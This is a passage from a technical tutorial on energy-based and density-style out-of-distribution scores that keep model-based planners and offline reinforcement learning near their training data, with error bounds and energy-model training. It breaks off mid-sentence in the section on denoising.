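# Energy-based and density-style scores for detecting out-of-distribution states in model-based planning

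## Why planning with a learned model leads away from the training data

In model-based planning, a program uses a model of its surroundings to predict the results of many possible courses of action, then carries out the one with the best predicted result. Classical engineering derives the model from physics. A newer approach avoids the derivation by training a neural network on recorded experience, but the network is dependable only near the data it was trained on. The search for the best predicted result then tends to end where the predictions are wrong. One remedy is to train a second function, called an out-of-distribution (OOD) score, and penalize plans that score badly. The score estimates how far a planned state and action lie from the training data, and "out of distribution" means where those data are absent or very sparse.

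### The planning loop

This section uses terms from reinforcement learning, the study of how a program can learn to act to collect reward. At time step $t$, the environment is in a state $s_t$. The program takes an action $a_t$ and receives a reward $r(s_t, a_t)$, a number that rates the step, and the environment moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$. For a walking robot, for example, the state could be its joint angles and velocities, the action a set of motor torques, and the reward its forward speed. The return is the sum of the rewards.

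A dynamics model $\hat f$ is a function that predicts $s_{t+1}$ from $s_t$ and $a_t$, fitted to recorded transitions. Feeding each prediction back in as the next state, with a new action each time, produces an imagined rollout. Boney, Kannala and Ilin (2019), in *Regularizing Model-Based Planning with Energy-Based Models*, write the planner's task over a horizon of $H$ steps as

$$\max_{a_t,\dots,a_{t+H}} \; \sum_{\tau=t}^{t+H} r(s_\tau, a_\tau) \quad \text{with} \quad s_{\tau+1} = \hat f(s_\tau, a_\tau).$$

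The problem is that the sum runs over states predicted by the learned model $\hat{f}$, which differ from the states the robot will visit.

When the model learns from images or other rich observations, researchers call it a world model. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, note that the term can mean anything from a learned transition function with a reward predictor to almost any learned simulator. A latent world model compresses each image into a list of features and predicts those features instead of pixels. Its user often specifies the task with a picture of the goal, and the planner looks for actions whose predicted final features are close to the picture's.

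Few planners execute a whole plan without making new observations along the way. In model-predictive control (MPC), the program plans $H$ steps, executes the first action, observes the resulting state, and plans again. Starting each plan from a fresh observation discards the accumulated prediction error, but every plan still relies on the same model.

Many systems search for plans with the cross-entropy method (CEM). It samples action sequences from a bell-shaped distribution, scores each by imagined rollout, keeps the best few, refits the distribution to them and repeats. According to Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, the version released with two recent latent world models samples 300 sequences and keeps 30 in each of 30 rounds, which takes 9,000 imagined rollouts per plan. They also found that the later rounds can make a plan worse.

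In Boney and colleagues' training loop, the robot keeps acting, and the dynamics model retrains after each episode on everything recorded so far. When a plan based on a false prediction fails, it produces data that correct the model. Offline reinforcement learning lacks this safeguard because it must choose how to act before trying anything, using only a fixed dataset that people or another controller gathered earlier. It often trains a policy, a function from states to actions, on imagined rollouts. Training a policy is also a search for high predicted return, so what follows applies to it as well.

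### Why the winning plan looks better than it is

Suppose that 300 candidate plans would all earn the same return, and that the dynamics model predicts each return with an independent, normally distributed error of mean zero and standard deviation 10. The planner picks the plan with the highest predicted return. The expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws is approximately $(0.2069\,\ln\ln n + 0.942)^4$ (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*), which is 2.88 for $n = 300$. The chosen plan's predicted return is therefore about 29 points too high on average, even though no single prediction is biased.

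Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named this effect and traced it to the selection alone. The proof takes one line, which Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out. Write $\tilde v_i$ for the predicted and $v_i$ for the true value of plan $i$, let $i^*$ be the plan with the best prediction and $i'$ the plan that is truly best. Then

$$\tilde v_{i^*} - v_{i^*} \;\ge\; \tilde v_{i^*} - v_{i'} \;\ge\; \tilde v_{i'} - v_{i'},$$

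and the right-hand side averages zero when predictions are unbiased. So the left-hand side, the disappointment, averages zero or more. It grows slowly with the number of candidates: 0.85 standard deviations for three, 1.54 for ten, and about 3.8 for 9,000 if their errors were independent, which in CEM they are not.

So far the error has done no harm, because every plan was equally good. If we add a plan that is truly 20 points better and that the model predicts exactly, the planner will choose it only about once in a thousand searches, because the model nearly always overestimates at least one of the other 300 plans by more than 20 points.

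Errors also differ in size, which pushes the search off the data. Suppose 150 of the 300 equally good plans stay close to the recordings and have errors with standard deviation 2, while the other 150 go far from them and have errors with standard deviation 10. The best of the nearby plans looks about 5 points better than it is, and the best of the distant ones about 26, so the planner picks a distant plan practically every time. It does this without favouring unfamiliar states as such. The distant plans have just as many large errors in the unfavourable direction, but the planner never picks the plans with those errors, so they don't offset the overestimates.

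Errors shared by all candidates don't affect their ranking, so a model that overrates every plan by 50 points still ranks them correctly. For errors that differ between candidates, Bakshi and Bose (2026) prove in *Goodhart in the Planner* that picking one plan out of $N$ can overstate the gain over the average candidate by at most $\sqrt{N-1}$ times the standard deviation of the errors. For 256 candidates that is about 16 standard deviations, compared with an average of 2.8 when the errors are independent and Gaussian. The worst case arises when one candidate has all the error, so a model that is nearly right almost everywhere can still be a poor one to plan with. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) makes the same point about decisions based on statistical models. A model can be accurate overall but overestimate a small subset of cases, which the optimiser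 then selects.

Bakshi and Bose also measured the effect by planning in the true simulator with a reward function learned from human judgements, so the learned reward was the only source of error. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, harder search cut the true return from 480 to 262. With the true reward, the same change raised it from 884 to 980. Search selects for errors in a learned reward in the same way as it selects for errors in learned dynamics.

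The optimizer's curse is milder when the alternatives differ in true value. If one plan is far better than the others, noise rarely hides it. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced some faulty simulation figures, but this pattern still held.

### Errors off the data, and errors that grow

The example assumed that the model's errors are larger far from the recordings. This is usually true of neural networks, because training constrains their predictions where there are examples, and elsewhere the output depends on how the network extrapolates. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) point out in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* that a model is trained to predict the next state after actions that somebody actually took, but planning uses it to predict the results of any action sequence that improves the objective. Some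 teams limit the actions by hand. The robot-arm experiments in *V-JEPA 2* (2025), which presents a video model from Meta, capped each sampled action at about 13 cm of movement because larger actions were rare in the training data. Such a cap does not prevent the planner from combining ordinary actions in an unfamiliar way.

Researchers call the result model exploitation, meaning that a planner or policy chooses actions because the dynamics model wrongly predicts a good outcome for them. This is most likely in regions with little data, and many definitions, including the one in *Analytic Planning under Uncertainty with Moment Closure* (2026), restrict it to those regions, though it can happen elsewhere. Pham and Bera (2026) note in *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* that an optimised plan need not leave the training distribution. A model can also be wrong well inside its training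 data, and no measure of coverage will detect such errors.

Long rollouts make matters worse. Let each prediction add a fresh error of at most $\epsilon$, and let the dynamics stretch an existing error by a factor of at most $L$ per step. The error then obeys $e_{h+1} \le L e_h + \epsilon$, and after $H$ steps

$$e_H \le \epsilon\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1},$$

which is the growth rate given in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $L = 1.2$ the bound is 0.26 after ten steps and 4.7 after twenty-five. If $L$ is below 1 the dynamics damp errors and the bound levels off. The formula also flatters the model by holding $\epsilon$ fixed. In practice a drifting rollout enters states with less data, where the fresh error per step is larger too.

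*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if one policy scores higher than another under the model but lower in reality. It proves that, for finite sets of states and actions, practically every imperfect model is exploitable for some pair of policies in any rich enough set. A short horizon limits the size of these reversals. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model's probability for any next-state event is off by at most 0.01. Over an effective horizon of ten steps, where the maximum total reward is 10, the paper's formula rules out reversals in which the policies' scores differ by more than about 0.8 both under the model and in reality. Over a hundred steps, where the maximum is 100, it rules out only those in which both differences exceed about 50.

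These are worst cases, and a short horizon with constant replanning can be enough to prevent them. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only small gaps between predicted and actual return on a simulated swing-up task, and attributes this to both measures. Planning can also fail because the search misses a good plan, rather than because it exploits the model. In 17 of 20 failures examined in *Search or Scoring?* (2026), the model rated a known solution above every recorded candidate, but CEM had not found it.

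### Density, energy and the score gradient

To keep a planner near the data, one needs a number for "near". Density is the natural candidate: the probability per unit volume that a model of the data assigns to an input. Suppose the recordings contain a robot's speed $x$, and the speeds follow a Gaussian with mean 2 m/s and standard deviation 0.5. Its density is

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, e^{-E(x)}, \qquad E(x) = \frac{(x-2)^2}{2 \cdot 0.5^2} = 2(x-2)^2, \qquad Z = 0.5\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 1.25.$$

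$E$ is the energy, the negative log of the density before normalisation. A state with low energy is well covered by the data. The energy is 0 at the mean, 2 at 3 m/s and 8 at 4 m/s. The constant $Z$, the partition function, makes the total probability equal 1.

For a Gaussian, $Z$ has a formula. For a neural network that outputs an energy, $Z$ is an integral over every possible input. If a transition consists of forty numbers, even a crude grid with ten values for each needs $10^{40}$ evaluations. But a planner only compares inputs. Since $\log p(x) = -E(x) - \log Z$, the difference between two log-densities is a difference of energies, and $Z$ cancels. If the energy is 2 at 3 m/s and 8 at 4 m/s, the density at 3 m/s is $e^{8-2} \approx 400$ times the density at 4 m/s. Boney and colleagues therefore replace the log-density of each imagined transition with its negative energy in the planning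 objective. The cancellation requires a single energy function and plans of equal length. Separately trained networks have different values of $Z$, so their raw energies are not comparable.

The score gradient is the gradient of the log-density with respect to the input, here $-4(x-2)$. Statisticians call this gradient "the score", which is easy to confuse with an OOD score. It is −4 at 3 m/s and −8 at 4 m/s, so it points back towards the mean, more strongly from further out. $Z$ vanishes here as well, because it does not depend on $x$. A planner that improves actions by following gradients can use the score gradient as a direction of correction. However, the size of the gradient does not measure coverage. Between two equal clusters of data, the gradient is zero at a point that may lie in an empty gap.

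The term "energy" is even easier to misread, because in work on latent world models it often means the distance between the predicted outcome and the goal. *V-JEPA 2* plans by minimising a "goal-conditioned energy function", the summed absolute difference between predicted features and goal features. Pham and Bera add a second goal-matching term and also call the total an energy, but they state that it does not certify support in the data. This kind of energy is a planning objective, and it is low whenever the model predicts success, including for plans that exploit the model's errors. A plan can therefore have very low goal-distance energy even when a density-style score would give it very high energy.

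### Missing data and real randomness

A prediction can be uncertain because the model was trained on too little data (epistemic uncertainty) or because the world itself is random (aleatoric uncertainty). Only epistemic uncertainty shrinks as recordings accumulate. If a loose stone holds a robot's weight half the time, ten thousand recorded steps will not settle whether it holds on the next one, but they will establish the odds, which a planner can use. An OOD score should respond only to epistemic uncertainty, because a planner that penalised every unpredictable outcome would avoid the stone even where the model predicts the odds perfectly.

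The usual alternative to density-style scores is ensemble disagreement. This method trains several dynamics models, often about five, on the same data from different random starting weights and measures the spread of their predictions. Near the data, the models make similar predictions, such as next speeds of 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0 m/s. Far from the data, they might predict 1.2, 3.5, 2.4, 0.3 and 2.9 m/s. If each model also predicts a variance, the ensemble can separate uncertainty due to randomness in the outcome from uncertainty due to a lack of data. On the loose stone, all five models would predict the same wide range of outcomes, and their agreement would indicate that the uncertainty comes from randomness. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the more general idea of planning with a probability distribution over the model's parameters, for which an ensemble is a rough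 and practical substitute.

Disagreement is useful because it compares the predictions themselves. If all five networks extrapolate well to a speed missing from the data, their predictions agree and the planner can use that speed, whereas a density score would penalize it. However, disagreement requires training and running several networks, and it can miss mistakes they share because they have the same design and data. A density-style score needs only one extra network beside a single dynamics model, but it measures how well a state fits the data, not whether the model is right about it. Boney and colleagues combined the two methods and improved planning by adding an energy penalty to an existing ensemble.

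## What to score, and what low density says about model error

A designer has to choose which of a plan's states, actions and predicted next states to score, and that choice determines which faults the score can detect. A harder problem, whatever the choice, is that planning requires an estimate of where the dynamics model is wrong, but the score only estimates where data are sparse.

### Which part of the plan to score

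Suppose a delivery robot was recorded only in a corridor, where it always drove fast, and in a kitchen, where it always drove slowly around a counter. Planning could then go wrong in several ways. Someone might carry the robot into a storeroom with no recordings, where the model predicts that one slow step leads back to the kitchen. The plan might call for driving fast in the kitchen. The model might predict that a slow step passes straight through the counter, or that a left turn moves the robot to the right. The table shows which of these faults a perfect density estimate would flag.

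| Scored input | Starts in storeroom | Drives fast in kitchen | Passes through counter | Turns left, moves right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | yes | no | no | no |
| State and action | yes | yes | no | no |
| Action and predicted next state | no | yes | no | no |
| State and predicted next state | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Full transition | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Boney and colleagues score the full transition $(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, which covers both the dynamics model's inputs and its prediction but requires the highest-dimensional density of the options. In *Lyapunov Density Models*, Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022) score only the state and action, which are the model's inputs. Their score misses a bad prediction from a familiar input unless the predicted state is unfamiliar and the score at the next step detects it.

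*Generative OOD-regularized Model-based Policy Optimization* (GORMPO; Tumay, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scores the action together with the predicted next state, but not the current state. The storeroom is a minor concern here because GORMPO builds on a method that starts its imagined rollouts from recorded states. But suppose the robot accelerates hard beside the kitchen door. The action is unusual in the kitchen, but the score stays good because the predicted position is in the corridor, where fast driving is normal.

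One can also score a whole trajectory. Boney and colleagues approximate the log-density of an imagined trajectory by summing the log-densities of its transitions. If each recorded step depends only on the current state and action, this sum counts the density of every intermediate state twice, so it favours common states more than the exact formula would. It also does not capture patterns longer than one step, such as circling the counter for an hour. This matters little for detecting model error, because a one-step model that predicts each step correctly will also predict the circling correctly.

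When the world model works on images, the designer must also choose between scoring raw pixels and scoring learned features. Pixels change with the lighting even when the task stays the same. Learned features can discard such details, but they can also discard whatever makes a scene new. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2021) points to "feature collapse", in which a network maps inputs that are far apart to nearly the same features, so a density over those features cannot recover the difference.

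### Joint and conditional density

The density of a full transition is a product of three factors:

$$p(s,a,s') = p(s)\; p(a \mid s)\; p(s' \mid s,a).$$

The factor $p(a \mid s)$, the probability that the recorded controller chose action $a$ in state $s$, is a poor guide to coverage. If one region of the state space has 100,000 recordings and the controller chose some action in 1% of them, the model has 1,000 examples of that action there. In a region with only ten recordings, all with the same action, the model has ten examples, but $p(a \mid s)$ is 1 instead of 0.01. The joint density $p(s,a)$ ranks the two cases correctly.

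The factor $p(s' \mid s,a)$ describes the true dynamics, so a low value means that the predicted outcome is unlikely to follow. This is the information a planner needs, but any estimate of the factor is itself a dynamics model, trained on the same recordings as the planner's model and extrapolating in the same places.

Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026), in *MEND*, split this conditional density further with Bayes' rule:

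$$p(s' \mid s,a) \;\propto\; p(s' \mid s)\; p(a \mid s,s').$$

The reachability factor $p(s' \mid s)$ is low if no action leads from $s$ to $s'$, as when the model predicts that the robot passes through the counter. The action factor $p(a \mid s,s')$ is low if a different action would explain the move, as when the action is a left turn but the model predicts a right turn. Both factors were tested on a latent world model in simulated navigation tasks, where a prediction counted as wrong if its error was above the median. Detection was measured by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random wrong prediction above a random correct one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

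In the simpler environment, a detector based on reachability reached 0.80 and the action factor reached 0.49. Adding the action to the reachability network did not help. The paper attributes this to the world model receiving the action as an input, so that even its wrong predictions tend to match the action. It predicts that the action factor will matter more in random environments. In a maze, the reachability detector reached only 0.69. Some errors also replace the true next state with another reachable one, and reachability cannot detect those.

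### Sparse data without error, and error without sparse data

A model can predict correctly where it has no data, for example when it extrapolates to a speed that nobody recorded. Lu and colleagues looked for such cases by replaying imagined rollouts in the true simulator and computing, for each step, the prediction error and the distance to the nearest recorded state and action. The error came in spikes, from which the rollouts could recover, rather than rising steadily as they drifted away from the data. Ensemble disagreement identified the worst tenth of prediction errors with an AUROC of 0.90, but the most distant tenth of inputs with only 0.79, so the two groups must have differed.

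A policy can also gain reward by leaving the data. In *MOPO*, Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) used recordings of a simulated cheetah running to train a policy to make it jump. The best recorded episode scored 1,809 under the new reward, and the learned policy averaged 4,017. Their penalty was based on the variance the models predicted, not on density. A density penalty strict enough to keep the policy within the running data would have ruled out the jump.

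Conversely, a model can be wrong where data are plentiful. A ball rolling towards the edge of a table stays on at 0.99 m but drops 70 cm at 1.01 m. A network that fits a smooth curve through this jump will be off by up to 35 cm near the edge, however many rolls are in the training data. If a technician wires a steering sensor backwards, ten thousand recordings will give a high density and a model that steers the wrong way. Ensemble disagreement would also miss this error.

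Density scores can also miss small regions where the dynamics follow different rules. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) studies models that are exact everywhere except in one such region. If the region accounts for one transition in a thousand, 1,000 independent samples miss it with probability $0.999^{1000} \approx 37\%$. The model then passes every test at the sampled points, but the planner can still exploit its error in the region. A smooth density estimate would treat the region as covered because the data around it are dense.

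*Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) claims that prediction error outside the data usually tracks epistemic uncertainty closely. Lu and colleagues' figures partly support this for ensemble disagreement. On data from other controllers, the rank correlation between disagreement and true error was about 0.8 for two simulated robots. On rollouts from policies that exploited the model, it stayed at 0.79 for one robot but fell to 0.61 for the other. The drop is worrying because a penalty has to correct those rollouts.

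The size of an error also doesn't determine how much harm it does. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) constructs a case in which an arbitrarily small error reverses the ranking of two actions. For instance, if the actions succeed with probability 0.50 and 0.49 but the model puts the worse one at 0.51, the planner picks the worse action, though this lowers its chance of success by only one percentage point. The paper also constructs a model that is completely wrong about one variable but still gives every policy its correct value, because no reward depends on that variable. In tests of two latent world models on a block-pushing task, *stable-worldmodel* (2026) found that the prediction errors of successful and failed plans largely overlapped. It concludes that unfamiliar inputs drive failure more than the size of the error does. It may also be that only some errors change which plan is chosen.

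A guarantee for a density penalty must therefore link low density to model error, and model error to lost return.

### From model error to lost return

*MOPO* provides the first link. Let $\eta(\pi)$ be the true expected return of a policy $\pi$, with a reward $t$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$ for a discount factor $\gamma < 1$. Let $\hat\eta(\pi)$ be the return the model predicts, and $V(s)$ the true expected return from state $s$. $T(s,a)$ and $\hat T(s,a)$ are the true and learned distributions over next states.

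Now define a hybrid return $W_j$, in which the first $j$ steps follow the learned dynamics and all later steps follow the true ones. $W_0$ is the true return, and $W_j$ approaches the model's return as $j$ grows. $W_j$ and $W_{j+1}$ differ only in how the robot leaves state $s_j$, so

$$W_{j+1} - W_j = \gamma^{j+1}\, \mathbb{E}\big[G(s_j,a_j)\big], \qquad G(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \hat T(s,a)} V(s') - \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T(s,a)} V(s').$$

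Adding up these differences cancels all the intermediate terms, which is why this is called a telescoping argument:

$$\hat\eta(\pi) - \eta(\pi) = \sum_{j \ge 0} \gamma^{j+1}\, \mathbb{E}\big[G(s_j,a_j)\big].$$

The expectation runs over imagined rollouts, so a program can add up a penalty along them without touching the real environment.

$G$ itself is out of reach because it depends on $V$. But if no reward exceeds $r_{\max}$ in size, $V$ cannot exceed $c = r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, and therefore $|G(s,a)| \le c\, d(s,a)$. Here $d(s,a)$ is the largest difference between the averages that $\hat T$ and $T$ give to any function with values between −1 and 1. It is 0 if the two distributions agree and 2 if they have no outcome in common. Suppose that a function $u$ satisfies $u(s,a) \ge d(s,a)$ everywhere. Subtracting $\lambda u$ from each reward, with penalty weight $\lambda = \gamma c$, gives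 a penalised return $\tilde\eta$ with

$$\eta(\pi) \;\ge\; \sum_{j \ge 0} \gamma^j\, \mathbb{E}\big[r(s_j,a_j) - \lambda u(s_j,a_j)\big] = \tilde\eta(\pi).$$

This holds for every policy at once, so no amount of optimisation can find one whose true return falls below its penalised return.

Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy with the best penalised return, and $\epsilon_u(\pi)$ the discounted sum of $u$ along the imagined rollouts of $\pi$. Then for any other policy $\pi$,

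$$\eta(\hat\pi) \ge \tilde\eta(\hat\pi) \ge \tilde\eta(\pi) \ge \eta(\pi) - 2\lambda\, \epsilon_u(\pi).$$

The factor of 2 arises because the penalty lowers the rating of $\pi$ by $\lambda\epsilon_u(\pi)$ and the model may underrate $\pi$ by up to the same amount. If $\pi$ is the controller that produced the recordings, $\epsilon_u(\pi)$ should be small, so the learned policy should do about as well as $\pi$ or better.

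The bound weakens quickly as the horizon grows. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between −1 and 1, $c$ is 10 and $\lambda$ is 9. An error bound of $u = 0.01$ at every step then subtracts 0.09 per step, or 0.9 in total, out of a best possible return of 10. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\lambda$ is 99 and the same error subtracts 0.99 per step, almost all of the largest possible reward.

The guarantee requires $u$ to be a valid bound on the model error. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls such a function an "error oracle", and *Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that nobody can compute the true model error, because the true dynamics are unknown. If $u$ is too large, the lower bound still holds but the policy becomes too cautious. If $u$ is too small somewhere, the true return can fall below the penalised return by up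 to $\lambda$ times the discounted shortfall. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a shortfall on the first step alone, where $u$ is 0.01 and $d$ is 0.5, can put the true return 4.4 below the penalised return. Optimisation also favours policies that pass through regions where $u$ is too small, for the same reason that it favours overrated plans.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their practical estimator, the largest standard deviation predicted by any model in an ensemble, has no such guarantee. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) cites results from COMBO, a later offline method, showing that unreliable uncertainty estimates harmed performance.

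### From distance to error: the Lipschitz bound

Suh, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fighting Uncertainty with Gradients*, connect density to error by way of distance. Write $x$ for a state and action together, $e(x)$ for the size of the model's prediction error there, and $x_c$ for the nearest recorded point. Assume that the error changes by at most $L_e$ per unit of distance, a limit known as a Lipschitz constant. Then

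$$e(x) \le e(x_c) + L_e\, \lVert x - x_c \rVert.$$

To bring in density, blur each of the $N$ recorded points with Gaussian noise of width $\sigma$ and call the resulting density $p_\sigma$. Its largest possible value in $n$ dimensions is $p_0 = (2\pi\sigma^2)^{-n/2}$, which it would reach if every recording sat exactly at $x$. No recording contributes more to $p_\sigma(x)$ than the nearest one does, and it follows that

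$$\lVert x - x_c \rVert \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \log \frac{p_0}{p_\sigma(x)}}.$$

After this substitution, the error bound rises as the density falls. Suh and colleagues state the result in terms of a smoothed distance to the data, which equals $-\sigma^2 \log p_\sigma$ up to a constant. Their printed formula has the factor $\sqrt{2L_e}$, but their definitions give $\sqrt{2}\,L_e$.

Suppose that the nearest of 10,000 recordings is 0.3 away, the others are too far away to contribute to the density, the error at the nearest recording is 0.01 and $L_e$ is 0.5. The plain distance then bounds the error at 0.16. From the density with $\sigma = 0.1$, we can only conclude that the nearest recording is within 0.52, which gives a bound of 0.27. With $\sigma = 0.01$, the bound is again 0.16. If the return changes by at most $L_V$ per unit of distance between states and the dynamics are deterministic, this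 bound can be used directly as $u$ in the MOPO argument, with $\lambda = \gamma L_V$.

The weak point is $L_e$, which Suh and colleagues admit is generally hard to obtain. One can estimate it by computing how fast the error changes between pairs of recorded points and applying extreme-value statistics to those slopes. But the bound also has to hold away from the data, where no slopes were measured. At the edge of the table, no finite $L_e$ exists. The constant also depends on units, because a distance that mixes metres with radians has no natural scale. *Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics* replaces plain distance with one derived from a learned latent dynamics model.

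In one result, Kang and colleagues instead assume that the error in the predicted reward is at most a constant divided by $\sqrt{p(s,a)}$, so a hundredfold drop in density allows ten times the error. This resembles how a statistical estimate improves with more samples. The assumption suits errors caused by too few recordings, but not the backwards sensor, whose error stays the same however many recordings there are.

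### From density to error by assumption: GORMPO

GORMPO assumes the link outright. Its penalty is

$$u(s',a) = \tanh\big(\max(\tau - \log p(s',a),\, 0)\big),$$

which is zero when the log-density exceeds a threshold $\tau$ and approaches 1 far below it. The theory rests on four assumptions, each of which has to hold for every possible input:

1. Rewards are at most $r_{\max}$ in size.
2. Model error follows density: $d(s,a) \le C\, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \hat T(s,a)}[u(s',a)] + \epsilon_{\text{approx}}$ for some constant $C$.
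3. The learned log-density is within $\epsilon_{\text{density}}$ of the true one.
4. The learned reward is within $\epsilon_{\text{reward}}$ of the true one.

Tumay and colleagues then repeat the telescoping argument with an extra term for reward error. Replacing the true density with the learned one changes the penalty by at most $\epsilon_{\text{density}}$, because neither $\tanh$ nor the maximum can enlarge a difference. With $\lambda = \gamma c C$, their first theorem states that for every policy

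$$\eta(\pi) \ge \tilde\eta(\pi) - K, \qquad K = \frac{\epsilon_{\text{reward}} + \lambda\, \epsilon_{\text{density}} + \gamma c\, \epsilon_{\text{approx}}}{1-\gamma}.$$

The second theorem compares the learned policy with any policy $\pi$ whose discounted sum of true penalties is at most $\delta + \epsilon_{\text{density}}/(1-\gamma)$:

$$\eta(\hat\pi) \ge \eta(\pi) - 2K - 2\lambda\left(\delta + \frac{\epsilon_{\text{density}}}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

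Bounded rewards are easy to accept. Assumption 2, that model error depends on density, is much stronger, and it constrains the model almost only on well-covered steps. Far below the threshold, $u$ is close to 1, and since $d$ never exceeds 2, a $C$ slightly above 2 satisfies the inequality automatically. Above the threshold, $u$ is zero, so the model's error must be at most $\epsilon_{\text{approx}}$ at every step. This rules out the table edge and the backwards sensor unless $\epsilon_{\text{approx}}$ is large. It also rules out cases where the model predicts a familiar state from an unfamiliar one, because $u$ ignores the current state.

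Tumay and colleagues argue that model errors are smaller in dense regions because those regions have more samples, but this assumes that the true dynamics are smooth. Held-out recordings can't settle whether errors are smaller there either, because, as *Deep SPI* (2025) points out, recorded data certify only a model's average accuracy on that data.

Tumay and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can verify the assumption about density error, because the true density is unknown. Taken literally, the assumption often fails, because the logarithm of the true density is minus infinity wherever that density is zero, and an estimator that assigns any positive density there has infinite error in log density. The proof can still hold because it needs only the two penalties to be close, and they never differ by more than 1. Kang and colleagues make the same pointwise assumption for simplicity and restate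 their results under a weaker, probabilistic one.

Numbers show how much accuracy the first theorem demands. Take $\gamma = 0.9$, $r_{\max} = 1$ and $C = 2$, so that $c = 10$ and $\lambda = 18$, and set $\epsilon_{\text{approx}} = \epsilon_{\text{reward}} = 0.01$. If the learned density is within about 10% of the true one everywhere, $\epsilon_{\text{density}}$ is 0.1 and the deduction $K$ is

$$\frac{0.01 + 1.8 + 0.09}{0.1} = 19.$$

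Returns lie between −10 and 10, so even a perfect penalised return of 10 guarantees a return of only −9. Density error accounts for 18 of the 19 points deducted. Reducing that error to 0.1% everywhere would cut the deduction to about 1.2, but no test on recorded data could confirm that accuracy. The penalty weight $\lambda$ in the theorem also depends on $C$, which is unknown, so Tumay and colleagues tune the weight by trial in a simulator.

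## Training an energy function on recorded transitions

An energy network takes an input, such as a transition $x = (s,a,s')$, and outputs a single number $E_\theta(x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. Low energy should mean that the recorded data cover the input well, so training lowers the energy of recorded transitions. It must also either raise the energy of something other than the data or fix how steeply the energy rises around the data. Otherwise, the network can improve its training objective by lowering its output everywhere at once. For example, subtracting 1,000 from every energy would improve the objective by 1,000 but leave the ranking of plans unchanged.

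### Maximum likelihood with sampled negatives

Maximum likelihood training makes the recorded transitions as probable as possible under the model. Since $-\log p_\theta(x) = E_\theta(x) + \log Z_\theta$, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{data}}[E_\theta(x)] + \log Z_\theta .$$

The second term removes the loophole, because subtracting 1,000 from every energy raises $\log Z_\theta$ by exactly 1,000. Nobody can compute $Z_\theta$ for a large network, but its gradient has a usable form, which Song and Kingma (2021), in *How to Train Your Energy-Based Models*, derive by differentiating the integral:

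$$\nabla_\theta \log Z_\theta = \frac{1}{Z_\theta}\int e^{-E_\theta(x)}\big(-\nabla_\theta E_\theta(x)\big)\,dx = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}[\nabla_\theta E_\theta(x)].$$

The gradient of the loss is therefore

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{data}}[\nabla_\theta E_\theta(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}[\nabla_\theta E_\theta(x)].$$

Gradient descent on the first term lowers the energy of the recorded transitions. The second term raises the energy of negative samples, which are inputs drawn from the model's density. A region with low energy but no recorded transitions produces many negative samples, so its energy rises. Once the model's density matches the data, the gradients of the two terms cancel on average.

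Langevin dynamics is the usual way to draw the negatives. It starts from some input $x_0$ and repeats

$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \frac{\epsilon^2}{2}\nabla_x E_\theta(x_k) + \epsilon z_k,$$

where $z_k$ is fresh standard normal noise and $\epsilon$ sets the step size. The gradient term moves the sample towards lower energy. The noise keeps it from settling at the bottom, so that the samples spread out according to the density. With enough sufficiently small steps, they follow $p_\theta$.

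The chain can need many steps. For the robot speeds with mean 2 m/s, energy $2(x-2)^2$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, each step moves the chain's average position 2% closer to the mean. A chain that starts at 4 m/s is still at 2.73 m/s on average after 50 steps, and it needs about 200 steps for its average to come within 0.04 m/s of the mean. Each weight update requires new negatives, and each step in generating them requires a gradient through the network.

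Most implementations therefore cut the chains short. In contrastive divergence, each chain starts at a recorded point and runs for a few steps. A variant continues the chains from the previous update instead of restarting them. Song and Kingma warn that short chains bias the updates, so the trained energy may not fit the data. This matters for planning because the network may assign low energy to a region far from the recordings. Short chains that start at the data never reach such a region, so training doesn't raise its energy, but a planner searching over thousands of action sequences may still find it.

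### Denoising

Denoising needs no negative samples, because it fits the slope of the energy around the data. Take a recorded input $x$, add Gaussian noise of width $\sigma$ to get $y$, and consider the best guess of $x$ given only $y$. In the squared-error sense, that guess is

$$g(y) = y + \sigma^2\,\nabla_y \log p(y),$$

where $p(y)$ is the density of the noisy data. Suppose the speeds have standard deviation 0.5 and the noise does too. The noisy speeds then have variance 0.5, so the score gradient at a noisy reading of 3 m/s is $-(3-2)/0.5 = -2$, and the best guess is $3 - 0.25 \cdot 2 = 2.5$ m/s. This is halfway between the reading and the mean, as one would expect when the data and the noise have equal spread.

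Boney and colleagues use this relation to train a deep energy estimator network (DEEN), which outputs an energy instead of a denoised input. The score gradient is $-\nabla_y E_\theta(y)$, so the network implies the denoiser $y - \sigma^2\nabla_y E_\theta(y)$. Training minimises its squared error:

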